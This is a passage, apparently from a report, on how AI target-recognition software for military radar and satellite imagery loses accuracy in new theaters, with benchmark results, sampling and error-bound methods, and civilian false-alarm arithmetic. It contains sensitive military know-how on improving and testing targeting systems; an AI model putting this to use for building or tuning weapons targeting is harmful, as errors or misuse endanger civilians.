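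A larger reported drop in accuracy is less trustworthy. In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, Milligan (2026) reports that a network's accuracy fell from 93 percent on MSTAR to 41 percent on images with off-center and rotated targets. Milligan says the second set came from ATRNet-STAR, the newer radar collection, but the results list MSTAR's military vehicle types, and ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian vehicles. Four of the ten types are also missing from the results for the first test. It is therefore unclear which images produced the 41 percent. Milligan gives sounder advice, which is to use MSTAR to develop and debug a recognizer but not to judge whether it is ready for operations.

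### What each change costs in radar images

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built the newer collection, *ATRNet-STAR*, because more than half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR. The project took nearly two years. Eight people spent six months collecting images with a drone, and then 14 labelers and two inspectors spent about four months labeling and checking them. The images cover 40 types of parked vehicle in five kinds of scene, mostly on calm, dry nights. The time this took gives some idea of how long a force would need to photograph a new theater properly.

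Liu and colleagues tested ten classification methods, changing one condition at a time. The table shows the best score in each test. Random guessing would score 2.5 percent.

| Change between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random split of the same images) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarization (the orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Downward angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
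| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Direction the vehicle faces, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 29.0% |

In these tests, performance fell by more than 50 points when the downward angle changed and by about 7 when the radar band changed. A new flight path can therefore matter more than a new radar band, which a planner might not expect. Zhou and colleagues explain that angles matter so much because a vehicle's radar image depends heavily on a few strongly reflecting points, such as corners, and even a fairly small turn can change which points those are. Two images of one truck may then differ more than images of two different trucks.

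The loss also grew with the size of the change. The method that did best overall in the downward-angle test was right 63.2 percent of the time at 30 degrees, 45.1 percent at 45 degrees and 21.3 percent at 60 degrees. Shaya's experiments showed a similar decline. With the number of training images held constant, adding more angles hardly helped, and adding one far from the test angle could lower accuracy. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent at 45 degrees, but one trained on the same number of images split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9 percent. This suggests that a force with time for only a few collection flights should fly them near the angle it will use in the war.

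Every method scored lower when the scene changed, and woodland was the worst scene. SARATR-X had the best score in familiar conditions, 96.4 percent, but scored only 2.7 percent in woodland, about the same as guessing. HDANet did best there, with 27.6 percent. It learns to outline the vehicle as well as identify it, which probably helps separate the vehicle from the trees. In a radar image, nearby trees can appear to lean over a vehicle and add their echoes to it. In the factory scene, the shadows of buildings hid some vehicles.

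No method did best on both the scene and angle tests. ConvNeXt, a general-purpose image network, led the downward-angle test with 43.1 percent but scored only 16.5 percent on new scenes. HDANet led on new scenes but scored 32.9 percent on angles. A force choosing between models therefore needs to know whether the new theater will differ more from the training data in scene or in angle, and a single average score would not show which model handles each difference better.

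Liu's group also developed SARATR-X and HDANet, and it has an interest in showing that the old benchmark was too easy. But its own models do badly in some of these tests, and Shaya, who works elsewhere, found a similar fall in performance on new scenes. Like Shaya's, the tests involve telling civilian vehicle models apart, so the results are better for ranking the changes than for predicting a military system's error rate. They also don't cover snow, since the team flew in dry weather. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody has systematically checked how radar detectors perform in bad weather.

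### Satellite images from other climates and disasters

Ordinary satellite photographs show the effect of changing region. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli built three sets of test images for *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, a paper presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025. One set covers 16 classes of object in tropical, dry and temperate climates. The other two show damaged and undamaged buildings, one in floods in India and the United States and the other after four hurricanes in North America.

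They trained six object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them. Two were older standard designs, two were more recent, and two, Grounding DINO and GLIP, had first learned from large collections of images paired with text. They compared each detector's score on images from its own training region or event with its score on images from elsewhere. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a detector finds more of the objects and draws fewer wrong boxes. They expressed the loss as

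performance drop = 100 × (familiar score − unfamiliar score) / familiar score.

When the training data came from a single climate, region or storm, performance dropped by 7 to 56 percent across climates, 51 to 93 percent between the two countries' floods and 53 to 86 percent between hurricanes. In the worst flood comparison, the score of the older detector Faster R-CNN fell from 25.5 to 1.8, while GLIP's fell from 30.7 to 11.9.

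These percentages don't show how low some scores were at the start. No detector trained on one climate scored above 13.1, even on familiar images. The 7 percent drop was a fall from 10.8 to 10.0, so even a poor detector can show a small drop. All the scores are lower than a simple count of correct labels would give, because the scoring is strict about how closely a box fits its object.

The hurricane results also show that places near each other can still differ. All four storms struck the same part of the world, yet the drops were mostly larger than those between climates. The tasks differ, so the two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable. Label shift probably contributed to the drops as well, since about 82 percent of the buildings in the training images of Hurricane Matthew were damaged, compared with 21 percent for Hurricane Florence.

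Grounding DINO and GLIP usually had the smallest drops in score, and Grounding DINO had the best overall balance across climates. Training on several climates or storms at once reduced the drops to between 6 and 47 percent for climates and between 25 and 81 percent for hurricanes. For images of Hurricane Florence, GLIP's drop shrank from 53 to 25 percent. In many cases, however, training on several storms slightly lowered scores on familiar hurricane images.

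Combining several climates gives a detector more images as well as more variety, so some of the benefit may come from quantity. Shaya kept the number of images fixed and found that more training angles didn't help, which may be why the two results seem to conflict. The distinction between quantity and variety hardly matters for a force with a large archive, but a force that can label only a few thousand images should choose ones close to the theater it expects.

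Some detection errors are more dangerous to civilians than others, but the benchmark's single score combines them. Al-Emadi and colleagues found that wrong labels caused more of the performance loss than any other error when detectors trained on tropical images were tested on dry regions. The next largest cause was boxes drawn around background for Grounding DINO and GLIP, and missed objects for Faster R-CNN.

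### Measuring the gap between two sets of images

Analysts can use unlabeled images of the new theater to estimate how much its differences from the training data affect the software, which a list of the differences does not show. Satellites and drones can often collect these images before the force arrives.

One method compares features. A neural network turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, before it chooses a label. Analysts feed old and new images through the same network and compare the two clouds of embeddings. Al-Emadi and colleagues plotted theirs in two dimensions, which shows whether the clouds separate but distorts the distances between them. A formula gives a single number instead. The Bhattacharyya distance, which Milligan used to compare types of vehicle, is

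B = −ln ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) dz,

where p(z) and q(z) are the distributions of embeddings in the old and new images. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

Another method trains a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. Analysts mix equal numbers of both, label each image only "old" or "new", train on half of them and test on the rest. If the classifier is wrong half the time, it has found no difference. Its error rate e can be converted into a distance,

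d = 2(1 − 2e),

which is 0 when e is 0.5 and 2 when e is zero. A classifier that errs on 5 percent of the images gives a distance of 1.8. Neighboring video frames should stay on the same side of the split, because a classifier can recognize near-copies without learning anything about the theater.

A large distance between the two datasets does not always mean many errors. The classifier may have told them apart by image format or a time stamp in the corner. In Liu and colleagues' data, changing the radar band had a statistically significant effect on how strongly vehicles reflected, but the best recognizer still scored 89.2 percent.

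The opposite mistake, missing a shift that matters, is more dangerous. Neither method can detect concept shift, such as fighters taking over civilian pickups, because the images look the same as before. Averaging can also obscure a rare object. If one image in a thousand shows a school bus of an unfamiliar shape, it barely changes either distance, however badly the recognizer handles it. Embeddings can hide mistakes too. If the network cannot tell a snow-covered tractor from a rocket launcher, it may give them nearly the same numbers, and the tractor then adds almost nothing to the measured gap.

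An inequality from learning theory shows what is missing. For a given model,

error in the new theater ≤ error on the old data + D/2 + λ.

D measures how well classifiers of a certain kind can tell the two sets of images apart, much like d above. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one model of the same type could reach on both sets. If identical pickups are civilian in one place and military in the other, no model can be right about them in both, so λ is large even when D is zero. Calculating λ requires labeled images. These distances can therefore indicate that a theater is unfamiliar, but measuring the software's accuracy there takes labeled local images.

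### An example: from summer desert to winter forest

The force, its software and both theaters in the sheet below are invented for illustration, but the figures in the last column come from the studies and cases already described.

| Condition | Training data: summer desert | New theater: winter forest | Known before arrival? | Evidence on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Drone radar, X band | Same radar | Yes | None expected. A new band cost about 7 points in the tests by Liu and colleagues |
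| Viewing angle | 15° and 30° downward | 45° to 60°, to see between trees | Mostly. Air defenses may force a change | Large. Shaya found average accuracy of 57% at 15° from the nearest training angle and 39% at 30° |
| Terrain | Sand and gravel | Spruce forest and villages | Yes, from maps and satellites | Large. The best method of Liu and colleagues scored 27.6% in woodland |
| Season and weather | Dry and clear | Snow cover, sleet, fog | Season yes, daily weather no | No radar figure. Maven's detection scores fell to 10–30% in Ukraine's snow |
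| Target types | Tanks and one rocket launcher | The same, plus a newer launcher | Mostly, from intelligence | A type missing from the training data gets the name of a familiar one |
| Target variants | Factory condition | Added armor, drone cages, white netting | Partly, from recent photographs | Unknown |
| Civilian objects | Pickups and water tankers | Tractors with trailers, logging trucks, buses | Mostly, from registers and street photographs | Unknown, and errors here could kill civilians |
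| Military share of vehicles | About half of the test images | Perhaps 20 in 1,000 | Only roughly | With 5% errors on each class, only 28% of the vehicles flagged as military would be military |
| People | Herders in light clothing | Hunters with rifles, groups gathering firewood | Partly. War changes habits | Unknown |

Before it deploys, the force can reduce one of these differences by flying the radar at 45 to 60 degrees over its own forests and adding those images to the training set. It cannot add up the last column to predict an error rate, because the radar tests changed one condition at a time, whereas nearly all of them change at once in the winter forest. The effects in the three entries marked "unknown", two of which concern civilians, may not be small.

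## Measuring accuracy in the new theater

The sheet for the winter forest gives no error rates for tractors, logging trucks or buses. To measure these rates, the force must collect images from the forest, establish what each one shows and count the software's mistakes. This work is slow and sometimes dangerous, so the force may want to estimate accuracy from unlabeled images instead.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that unlabeled images are not enough in general. They studied classifiers that return a list of plausible labels, which should include the right one at least, say, 90 percent of the time for every class. If identical pickups are military in one theater and civilian in another, a method that uses only old labels and new images must give the same answer in both, so it either fails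 in one of them or lists both labels, which doesn't help anyone decide. A method can work without new labels if the new theater is related to the training data in a known way, for example if only the proportions of the classes have changed, but checking this usually requires labeled local images.

### Drawing and labeling a local sample

Testers first define what they are sampling, such as every vehicle visible in a week of drone flights over the forest. They must include vehicles the software did not flag, because a sample of only its alarms can reveal false alarms but not misses. They then divide the vehicles into groups, called strata, by place, weather, time of day and rough type, and pick at random within each group. If they picked whatever was easiest to check, the sample would contain too many vehicles near the force's own bases.

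A random sample might contain hundreds of ordinary cars and one ambulance. Testers therefore need to over-sample civilian objects, especially rare ones and those that resemble targets. Suppose they label 300 pickups and 300 tractors with trailers, all civilian, and the software wrongly flags 3 pickups and 30 tractors as targets, giving false-alarm rates of 1 percent and 10 percent. Pooling the two groups gives 5.5 percent, which is misleading if 95 percent of these vehicles in the theater are pickups. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a correction that weights each class's result by how often that class should occur in use. Here it gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 percent. That is the right average, but the software still flags one tractor in ten. A random sample of 600 would have included only about 30 tractors, too few to measure their rate well.

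Testers can also focus their labeling on inputs the model probably got wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides the inputs into strata and, within each, gives inputs a higher chance of selection when the model's scores suggest an error. It then weights each result to correct for the uneven selection. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong about 1 percent of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate with about one ninth of the mean squared error of a random sample. The gain was smaller on most other datasets, and on a different set of digits, selecting by score without strata did better. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of labels needed within each stratum once the strata are fixed.

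Any method that uses the model's scores to choose which vehicles to label can miss silent failures. If the model gives a tractor a high score as a launcher, the tractor is unlikely to be chosen for labeling. The accuracy estimate is still correct on average if every vehicle has some chance of being chosen, but a small sample may include none of these high-scoring mistakes and make the error rate look too low. Testers should therefore reserve part of the sample for vehicles drawn at random from those with high scores.

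The software's developers should not label the sample. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls for an independent test dataset that developers never see and that shares no items with the training data. The dataset must be representative of operations, include examples unlike the training data and grow over time. It may also contain synthetic images, but these alone cannot show how the software performs on real ones.

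Labelers also need better information than the software had, such as from a site visit, a close photograph or residents' accounts, and they should not see the software's answer before giving their own. Otherwise they may repeat its mistake. In enemy-held territory they may have nothing better than a sharper image, which can show that a vehicle is a pickup but not who is using it. They should separately report how many vehicles they can't identify, because dropping those vehicles would remove many of the hardest cases and raise the measured accuracy.

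### Why one accuracy figure hides the danger

In the earlier traffic example, most flags were wrong once military vehicles became rare. The table extends that example to include overall accuracy and a rise in the false-alarm rate. The detector finds 90 percent of military vehicles and at first wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. Each row covers 1,000 vehicles.

| Vehicles and false-alarm rate | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Alarms that are right | Overall accuracy |
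|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 military, 900 civilian, 2% | 90 | 18 | 83% | 97.2% |
| 10 military, 990 civilian, 2% | 9 | 20 | 31% | 97.9% |
| 10 military, 990 civilian, 6% | 9 | 59 | 13% | 94.0% |

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which deals with systems that flag people, gives the general formula:

share of alarms that are right = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

Here π is the military share of all vehicles, s is the share of military vehicles the detector finds, and q is the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags.

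When military vehicles drop from 100 to 10 in every 1,000, overall accuracy rises slightly even though most alarms are now wrong, because the detector classifies civilian vehicles more accurately than military ones and there are now more of them. Software that flagged nothing would be 99 percent accurate on the same road. If the false-alarm rate also triples, accuracy is still 94 percent, which would sound reassuring in a report even though 59 of the 68 flagged vehicles are civilian.

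Under label shift alone, the number of wrongly flagged civilian vehicles rises only from 18 to 20, so the effect on civilians depends on how the force uses the alarms. If analysts investigate every alarm thoroughly, they have about as many civilian vehicles to clear as before. If commanders expect a fixed number of strikes a day, the shift matters more, because a smaller share of the candidates are real targets.

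*Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) tested how label shift, a change in how common each class is, affects models that mark defects in images. The models' F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real defects found, fell sharply when defects were rarer in use than in the training data, but barely fell when they were more common. A force that moves from an armored front to a busy civilian road faces the more damaging change, because military targets are rarer there.

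A useful test report gives the false-alarm rate for each type of civilian object, at the score threshold the unit will use. It should also include how often the software misses people standing near a real target. Those misses can make an attack look safer than it is, and the false-alarm rate does not count them.

### How many labeled vehicles are enough

Suppose the software makes no false alarms in n independent trials. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95 percent confidence:

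p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without an error rule out rates above about 1 percent, and ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes 3,000. A single error in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. Even a 1 percent bound may be too weak, because it allows up to 100 false alarms a day on roads that carry 10,000 civilian vehicles a day.

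The bound applies to each class separately, so 300 clean trials on cars provide no bound for ambulances. If testers check ten civilian classes and want all ten bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence, they need about 530 clean trials per class instead of 300. In the problem Han and colleagues studied, the number of labels needed per class likewise grows with the logarithm of the number of classes. Rare classes require even more labeling. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, testers who label vehicles in the order they appear would need to label about 300,000 to collect 300 ambulances.

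When errors do occur, evaluators usually try to measure their rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a margin of error of about z√(p/n) on either side of a small measured rate p, where n is the number of cases tested and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. At that confidence level, measuring a false-alarm rate near 2 percent to within one percentage point requires testing the system on about 770 civilian vehicles.

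All these numbers assume independent trials, and images from a war zone rarely are. Ten frames of one parked tractor are nearly the same trial ten times. A standard correction for samples with m images of each vehicle is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how similar the results are for images of the same vehicle, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 300 images show 30 vehicles ten times each and ρ is 0.8, the sample is worth about 37 independent trials. With no errors, the bound is then about 8 percent instead of 1 percent. Vehicles photographed on the same foggy morning are also related, so testers need many places and days as well as many vehicles.

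A study in two German mines shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the choice of test data. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained networks to locate a person from small magnetic distortions recorded by a phone. When they split overlapping stretches of the same recordings at random between training and testing, the median score was 0.992. With a new person and phone in the test, the same settings scored 0.532. Nearly three years later they collected 60,709 new readings, but on only two walks. They treated the readings as a sample of two and concluded that they could not estimate how results vary from walk to walk.

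Results from a large independent sample still apply only to the conditions and software version tested. Platte and colleagues trained one design 77 times with identical settings, and 34 of the resulting networks failed completely, so a good score for one trained network does not show that another of the same design will perform well. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives broader reasons why test results are hard to generalize: models can react to small changes in their input, their inner workings are hard to inspect, and developers change the models often.

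### Separating a real decline from an artifact of scoring

A score can be lower in the new theater partly because of how testers calculate it. When Platte and colleagues tested their old networks on the new recordings, the best group's median score fell by 47 points, from 0.656 to 0.187. But 53 of the original 95 locations were no longer accessible, and each counted as zero in the average over all 95. Those zeros alone accounted for 23.5 of the 47 points.

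The researchers also reconstructed the location markers from old plans, so some answers may have been counted as wrong only because a boundary had moved. Counting neighboring locations as correct recovered 21.4 points, though random guessing would have produced about half that gain. The researchers concluded that the magnetic signals themselves could explain at most about 23 points of the loss.

The same thing can happen to a target recognizer if its average score includes a launcher that the new enemy doesn't own. Removing the launcher from the average makes the comparison fair, but it can also hide errors. Some of the mine networks had competitive scores on the accessible locations even though more than 40 percent of all their predictions were for inaccessible ones. Testers should also count how often the recognizer reports equipment that is not in the theater. If they are sure of the enemy's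 inventory, they can count these errors without labeling any images.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the software's confidence scores. If the scores for 1,000 new images average 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 90 percent. This works only if the software is still well calibrated. For the failed Air Force program, the estimate would have been about 90 percent.

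*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates of accuracy made without labeled data, using a coastal radar in Yantai, China. The radar recorded two steel buoys and passing cargo ships over three days in November 2022, in calmer and rougher seas. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on data from one recording period, and tested each on the other 70 periods. A detector's average confidence overestimated its accuracy, especially when it performed badly. For telling targets from sea clutter, the error rate estimated from confidence was off by 32.2 percentage points on average. That average gives equal weight to periods with high and low true error rates, so the many easy periods don't dominate it.

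Their remedy, probabilistic optimal transport, calculates the smallest change to the detector's probabilities that would make them match the class proportions in the training data, and uses the size of that change as the estimated error rate. Suppose half of the training examples were targets, but in rough seas the detector labels 90 percent of the echoes as targets, with a confidence of 0.95 in every label. Its average confidence implies an error rate of 5 percent, but if half of the echoes are still targets, at least 40 percent of the labels must be wrong. Probabilistic optimal transport gives an estimate of 41 percent.

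The remedy reduced the average gap from 32.2 points to 3.8. A second version, which limits the influence of extreme outputs, reduced it to 2.2. With five classes, the gap was 38.3 points for average confidence, 9.5 for the first version of the remedy, and 6.2 for the second.

These are large improvements, but they depend on the class proportions staying nearly the same. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed radar watching the same buoys for three days, but poor for a force that moves to another country. If half of the training vehicles were military and only 1 percent are in the new theater, the remedy would put a perfect detector's estimated error rate at 49 percent. Underestimating the error rate is more dangerous. Suppose 10 percent of the training vehicles were military, only 1 percent are now, and the detector confidently flags 10 percent. At least nine in ten alarms are false, yet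 the proportions match those in training and the estimated error rate is close to zero.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, found a similar weakness in a related method when they estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. When a simulated database fault corrupted the records but customers behaved as before, the method's estimate was off by 0.05, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed. When the mix of customers changed instead, the method was off by 0.41, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. Another method, which gives more weight to old labeled cases that resemble the new ones, was off by 0.16 for the fault and 0.01 for the change in customers. To choose between such methods, a military force would have to know whether its sensor or the traffic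 had changed, and both may have changed at once.

In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) use one unlabeled image to predict how many people a detector will find, and how many false alarms it will raise, at every score threshold in conditions like those in the image. They added 17 kinds of artificial damage, including blur, noise and fog, to labeled photographs and measured how the detector behaved in each condition. They then trained a small network to predict that behavior from the detector's internal signals.

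The predicted curves, which plot the share of alarms that are correct against the share of people found, were off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for always predicting average behavior. Using the predictions to choose a threshold for each image raised the share of people found from 51.2 to 56.6 percent, but more than doubled false alarms per image, from 0.15 to 0.33. The researchers chose thresholds to maximize the F1 score, which is unsuitable where a false alarm may lead to an attack.

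Becker and colleagues also tried to keep false alarms below 0.1 per image. Using the method's predictions without further calibration pushed the rate over that limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions. Calibration on labeled images kept the rate within the limit in the test, though they say it does not guarantee this under unfamiliar shifts. Nearly all the evidence comes from artificial damage to ordinary photographs, and outside the conditions used to train it, the method can do worse than predicting average behavior. It could help a unit adjust to fog or a dirty lens if the developers had measured the effects beforehand, but it cannot detect that local tractors resemble launchers.

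### Signs of trouble during use

A unit can track how often the software raises an alarm, but this rate alone doesn't show whether the detector has become less accurate. In the earlier table, the detector flags about 29 of 1,000 vehicles when 10 are military and the false-alarm rate is 2 percent. If the false-alarm rate rises to 6 percent, it flags about 68. It would also flag about 68 if the false-alarm rate stayed at 2 percent but an enemy advance raised the number of military vehicles among the 1,000 to 55. The number of alarms can also stay steady while the detector gets worse, because new false alarms can replace targets that it has begun to miss.

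A change in the mix of labels, such as many more launchers and fewer trucks, is also ambiguous. Statistical methods can estimate the true class proportions from the detector's outputs, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) assumes that each class looks the same as before, and snow breaks that assumption. With 68 alarms and the old error rates, a simple estimate of this kind would put the military share at 5.5 percent when it is really 1 percent, and the false alarms would look like an enemy build-up.

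Operators may also start rejecting more of the software's suggestions. This is more direct evidence, because a person has looked at the image and disagreed. But the increase can also come from a new crew, stricter orders or images that are hard for people too. A low rejection rate is weak evidence of accuracy if operators are rushed, as the Maven officer's "Accept. Accept. Accept." suggests, and it doesn't cover civilians whom the software never marked.

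Leest and colleagues note that measures of change in the data correlate only weakly with loss of performance. An unusual alarm rate or a rise in rejections is therefore a reason to label new images promptly. Some failures produce neither, so a unit also needs to check a small random sample at regular intervals, covering accepted alarms as well as vehicles and people the software left unmarked.

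## Filling gaps with synthetic imagery and general-purpose vision models

A local sample may show that the software mistakes snow-covered tractors for launchers or overlooks launchers under white netting. Developers need more training images to correct either fault, but they may have hardly any that show the enemy's equipment. They can generate synthetic images or start from a large vision model already trained on millions of other pictures.

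### Why real images are scarce and how developers replace them

Armed forces restrict access to their own imagery, and they can't photograph an enemy's launchers at will. Researchers at the Dutch research organization TNO collected from the web 959 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, including the Russian T-90 tank, for *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026). War eventually produces more images through combat footage, as it has in Ukraine, but a force entering a new theater has to choose its software before such footage exists.

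Radar images are scarcer still, because someone has to fly a radar past the vehicle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article by the developers of a radar collection discussed below, gives the expense of these flights as the likely reason that researchers still relied on MSTAR when it was more than 20 years old. Each vehicle also requires a very large number of images, because its radar image changes with the viewing direction, the position of the turret and doors, the equipment on its hull and the ground beneath it.

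Simulating radar images is much faster than collecting real ones. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated ten vehicles from 720 directions and at three downward angles, for a total of 21,600 images. One graphics card produced them in about seven minutes. Repeating the process for 30 variants of the ground gave 648,000 images in under four hours. Collecting the real radar images for ATRNet-STAR took nearly two years.

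To make a synthetic photograph, developers can place a 3D model of a vehicle in a virtual scene and render it as a video game would. They already know the correct label because they chose the vehicle. A radar simulator also uses a 3D model, but calculates how radar waves bounce off the vehicle and the ground. Developers can also use an image generator such as FLUX, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step to match a text description. General-purpose generators were trained on few military scenes and often get the details of a particular vehicle wrong, so Fokkinga and colleagues trained a separate version for each vehicle type on 8 or 24 photographs.

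Pasting real vehicles into new backgrounds weakens the association in training data between a vehicle and its usual terrain. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defense researchers, describes a study in which inserting rare types of vehicle into drone images improved detection. The method suits photographs better than radar images because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it. A tank cut from a desert radar image therefore includes some echoes from the desert ground.

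### How a model learns the simulator's marks

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of accuracy when a model trained on simulated images is used on real ones. It begins with details the simulator leaves out. SAMPLE's developers report that their virtual ground is flat and uniformly rough, with no rocks or plants, and that their 3D vehicles have no dents or dirt. The simulator also approximates the physics of radar waves, because a full calculation would take too long. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) adds that the uniform ground gives SAMPLE's synthetic backgrounds a noticeably different grain from real ones.

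Synthetic photographs have similar faults. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that synthetic images tend to vary less in fine detail than real ones, probably because the virtual surfaces have a limited range of textures.

A network trained on simulated radar images can learn to separate classes by effects that exist only in the simulator. For example, perfectly flat ground acts like a mirror and returns a strong, regular echo from the side of a vehicle. A network that relies on that echo will do worse on real ground, which scatters the waves. Camus and colleagues trained networks on different virtual grounds and tested them on real MSTAR images. Accuracy was 77.9 percent when the simulator left out reflections between vehicle and ground, 79.4 percent with flat ground, and between 82.3 and 86.4 percent with various kinds of rough ground.

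Mixing real and synthetic images could create a more dangerous shortcut if the mix differs between classes. Suppose a force has plenty of real pictures of military vehicles and fills the gap in civilian ones with simulated tractors and buses. The network can then separate the two groups by telling real images from simulated ones. In the field every image is real, so a real tractor would have the feature the network associates with military vehicles. If the military images were the simulated ones instead, the network would tend to miss real launchers. This is an inference from how networks use shortcuts, not a measured result on civilian vehicles, but developers can guard against the problem with little effort by including both real and simulated images of every class.

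### SAMPLE and its flattering scores

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE in 2019 so that researchers could directly study the gap between real and simulated radar images. The public version contains about 1,300 pairs, each with a real image of a military vehicle and a simulated one made with matching settings. At a radar wavelength of about three centimeters, even a small hatch can change the echo, so the developers compared their 3D models with photographs from the original MSTAR flights and moved doors, hatches and equipment to match.

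A network trained and tested on real images scored almost perfectly. When the developers trained one only on the simulated images, its accuracy on real images fell sharply, even though the paired images looked alike. In a plot of the network's embeddings, real and simulated images of the same vehicle usually lay next to each other but did not fully overlap.

*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) combined several training methods that help networks handle unfamiliar data. The resulting networks classified almost 95 percent of SAMPLE's real images correctly without having trained on any real images.

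That score depended on conditions that a force could not reproduce in war. The 3D models matched the individual vehicles in the test, down to their open hatches. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that SAMPLE's developers had also shifted each real image so that the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated twin. This alignment requires already knowing which vehicle the image shows. The images also cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around a vehicle. Camus and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favorable setting. About one label in three was wrong in that setting, while a force that trusted the first score would have expected about one in 20.

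### Randomizing scenes and adapting features

Since nobody can model the new theater exactly, developers often randomize the simulation's lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses as widely as they can, hoping the real scene will fall within the range. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which adding variation helped more than adding realism. But they also note that developers can't vary a condition they haven't thought of.

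In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) applied this method to radar. They used 3D models from the internet without matching them to the test vehicles. During training they randomly varied the image resolution, the background, the sensor noise and the vehicle's position, and sometimes removed its brightest points. Networks trained on images from one simulator, MOCEM, correctly classified 80.6 percent of real MSTAR images, while those trained on images from another, Salsa, reached 86.4 percent. The 3D models and the training method were the same, so the choice of simulator alone made a difference of almost six points. Training on images from both raised accuracy to 87.9 percent.

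The networks most often confused two similar tanks, labeling about 20 percent of T-72 images as T-62s. This error would rarely matter for distinction if the enemy owns both. The ten MSTAR types include a bulldozer and a truck but no bus, car or farm tractor, so the accuracy figure is of little use for judging the danger to civilians. The researchers also matched the simulated radar's resolution and noise to those of the real one. A force can do this for its own sensor, but it can't match simulated vehicles to the enemy's in the same way.

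The team reports similar results on a second set of real images, which it had never seen when it trained the networks and which show different targets and come from a different radar. This blind test is better evidence than the MSTAR score, because researchers have had decades to learn what works on MSTAR.

In the 2026 study, Camus and colleagues also varied the ground. A group of five networks trained on nine rough surfaces scored 87 percent, about the same as networks trained on the single best surface. The researchers could identify the best surface only by testing on real images, so a force that has no real images of the new theater could train on all nine instead.

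Another approach tries to make the network's features the same for simulated and real images. Developers add a second classifier that looks at the features and guesses whether the image is simulated. The main network then learns to minimize

L_label − w · L_source,

where L_label measures its errors on the vehicle labels, L_source measures the second classifier's errors, and w sets how much weight those errors get. The network is rewarded for features that identify the vehicle but don't reveal where the image came from. It needs real images for this, although they don't have to be labeled.

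Hofmeijer and colleagues report only limited gains from this approach in object detection. Vehicles fill a small part of most images, so the network mainly learns to make the backgrounds alike. Newer versions also compare features of individual objects. But even when the simulated and real features match perfectly overall, a simulated tractor can have features similar to a real launcher's, because the second classifier doesn't take vehicle type into account.

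Developers can instead alter the simulated images to look like measured ones. Camus and colleagues describe networks that did this and reached almost 95 percent accuracy. But the method needs real images to imitate and failed on vehicle types for which it had none, so it can't help with a new launcher that nobody has photographed.

### What a few real photographs add

The TNO experiments show how much a small number of real images can help. Fokkinga and colleagues trained a detector to find and name the 15 vehicle types and tested it on 449 real photographs. The score is again mean average precision, but this version accepts any box that overlaps the correct one by at least half. Each synthetic collection contained 150 images per type.

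Rendered images alone gave a score of 26.6. The other results depended on how many real photographs of each type the researchers had.

| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, rendered and generated | 79.1 | 88.4 |
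| Real, rendered and generated from 3D outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

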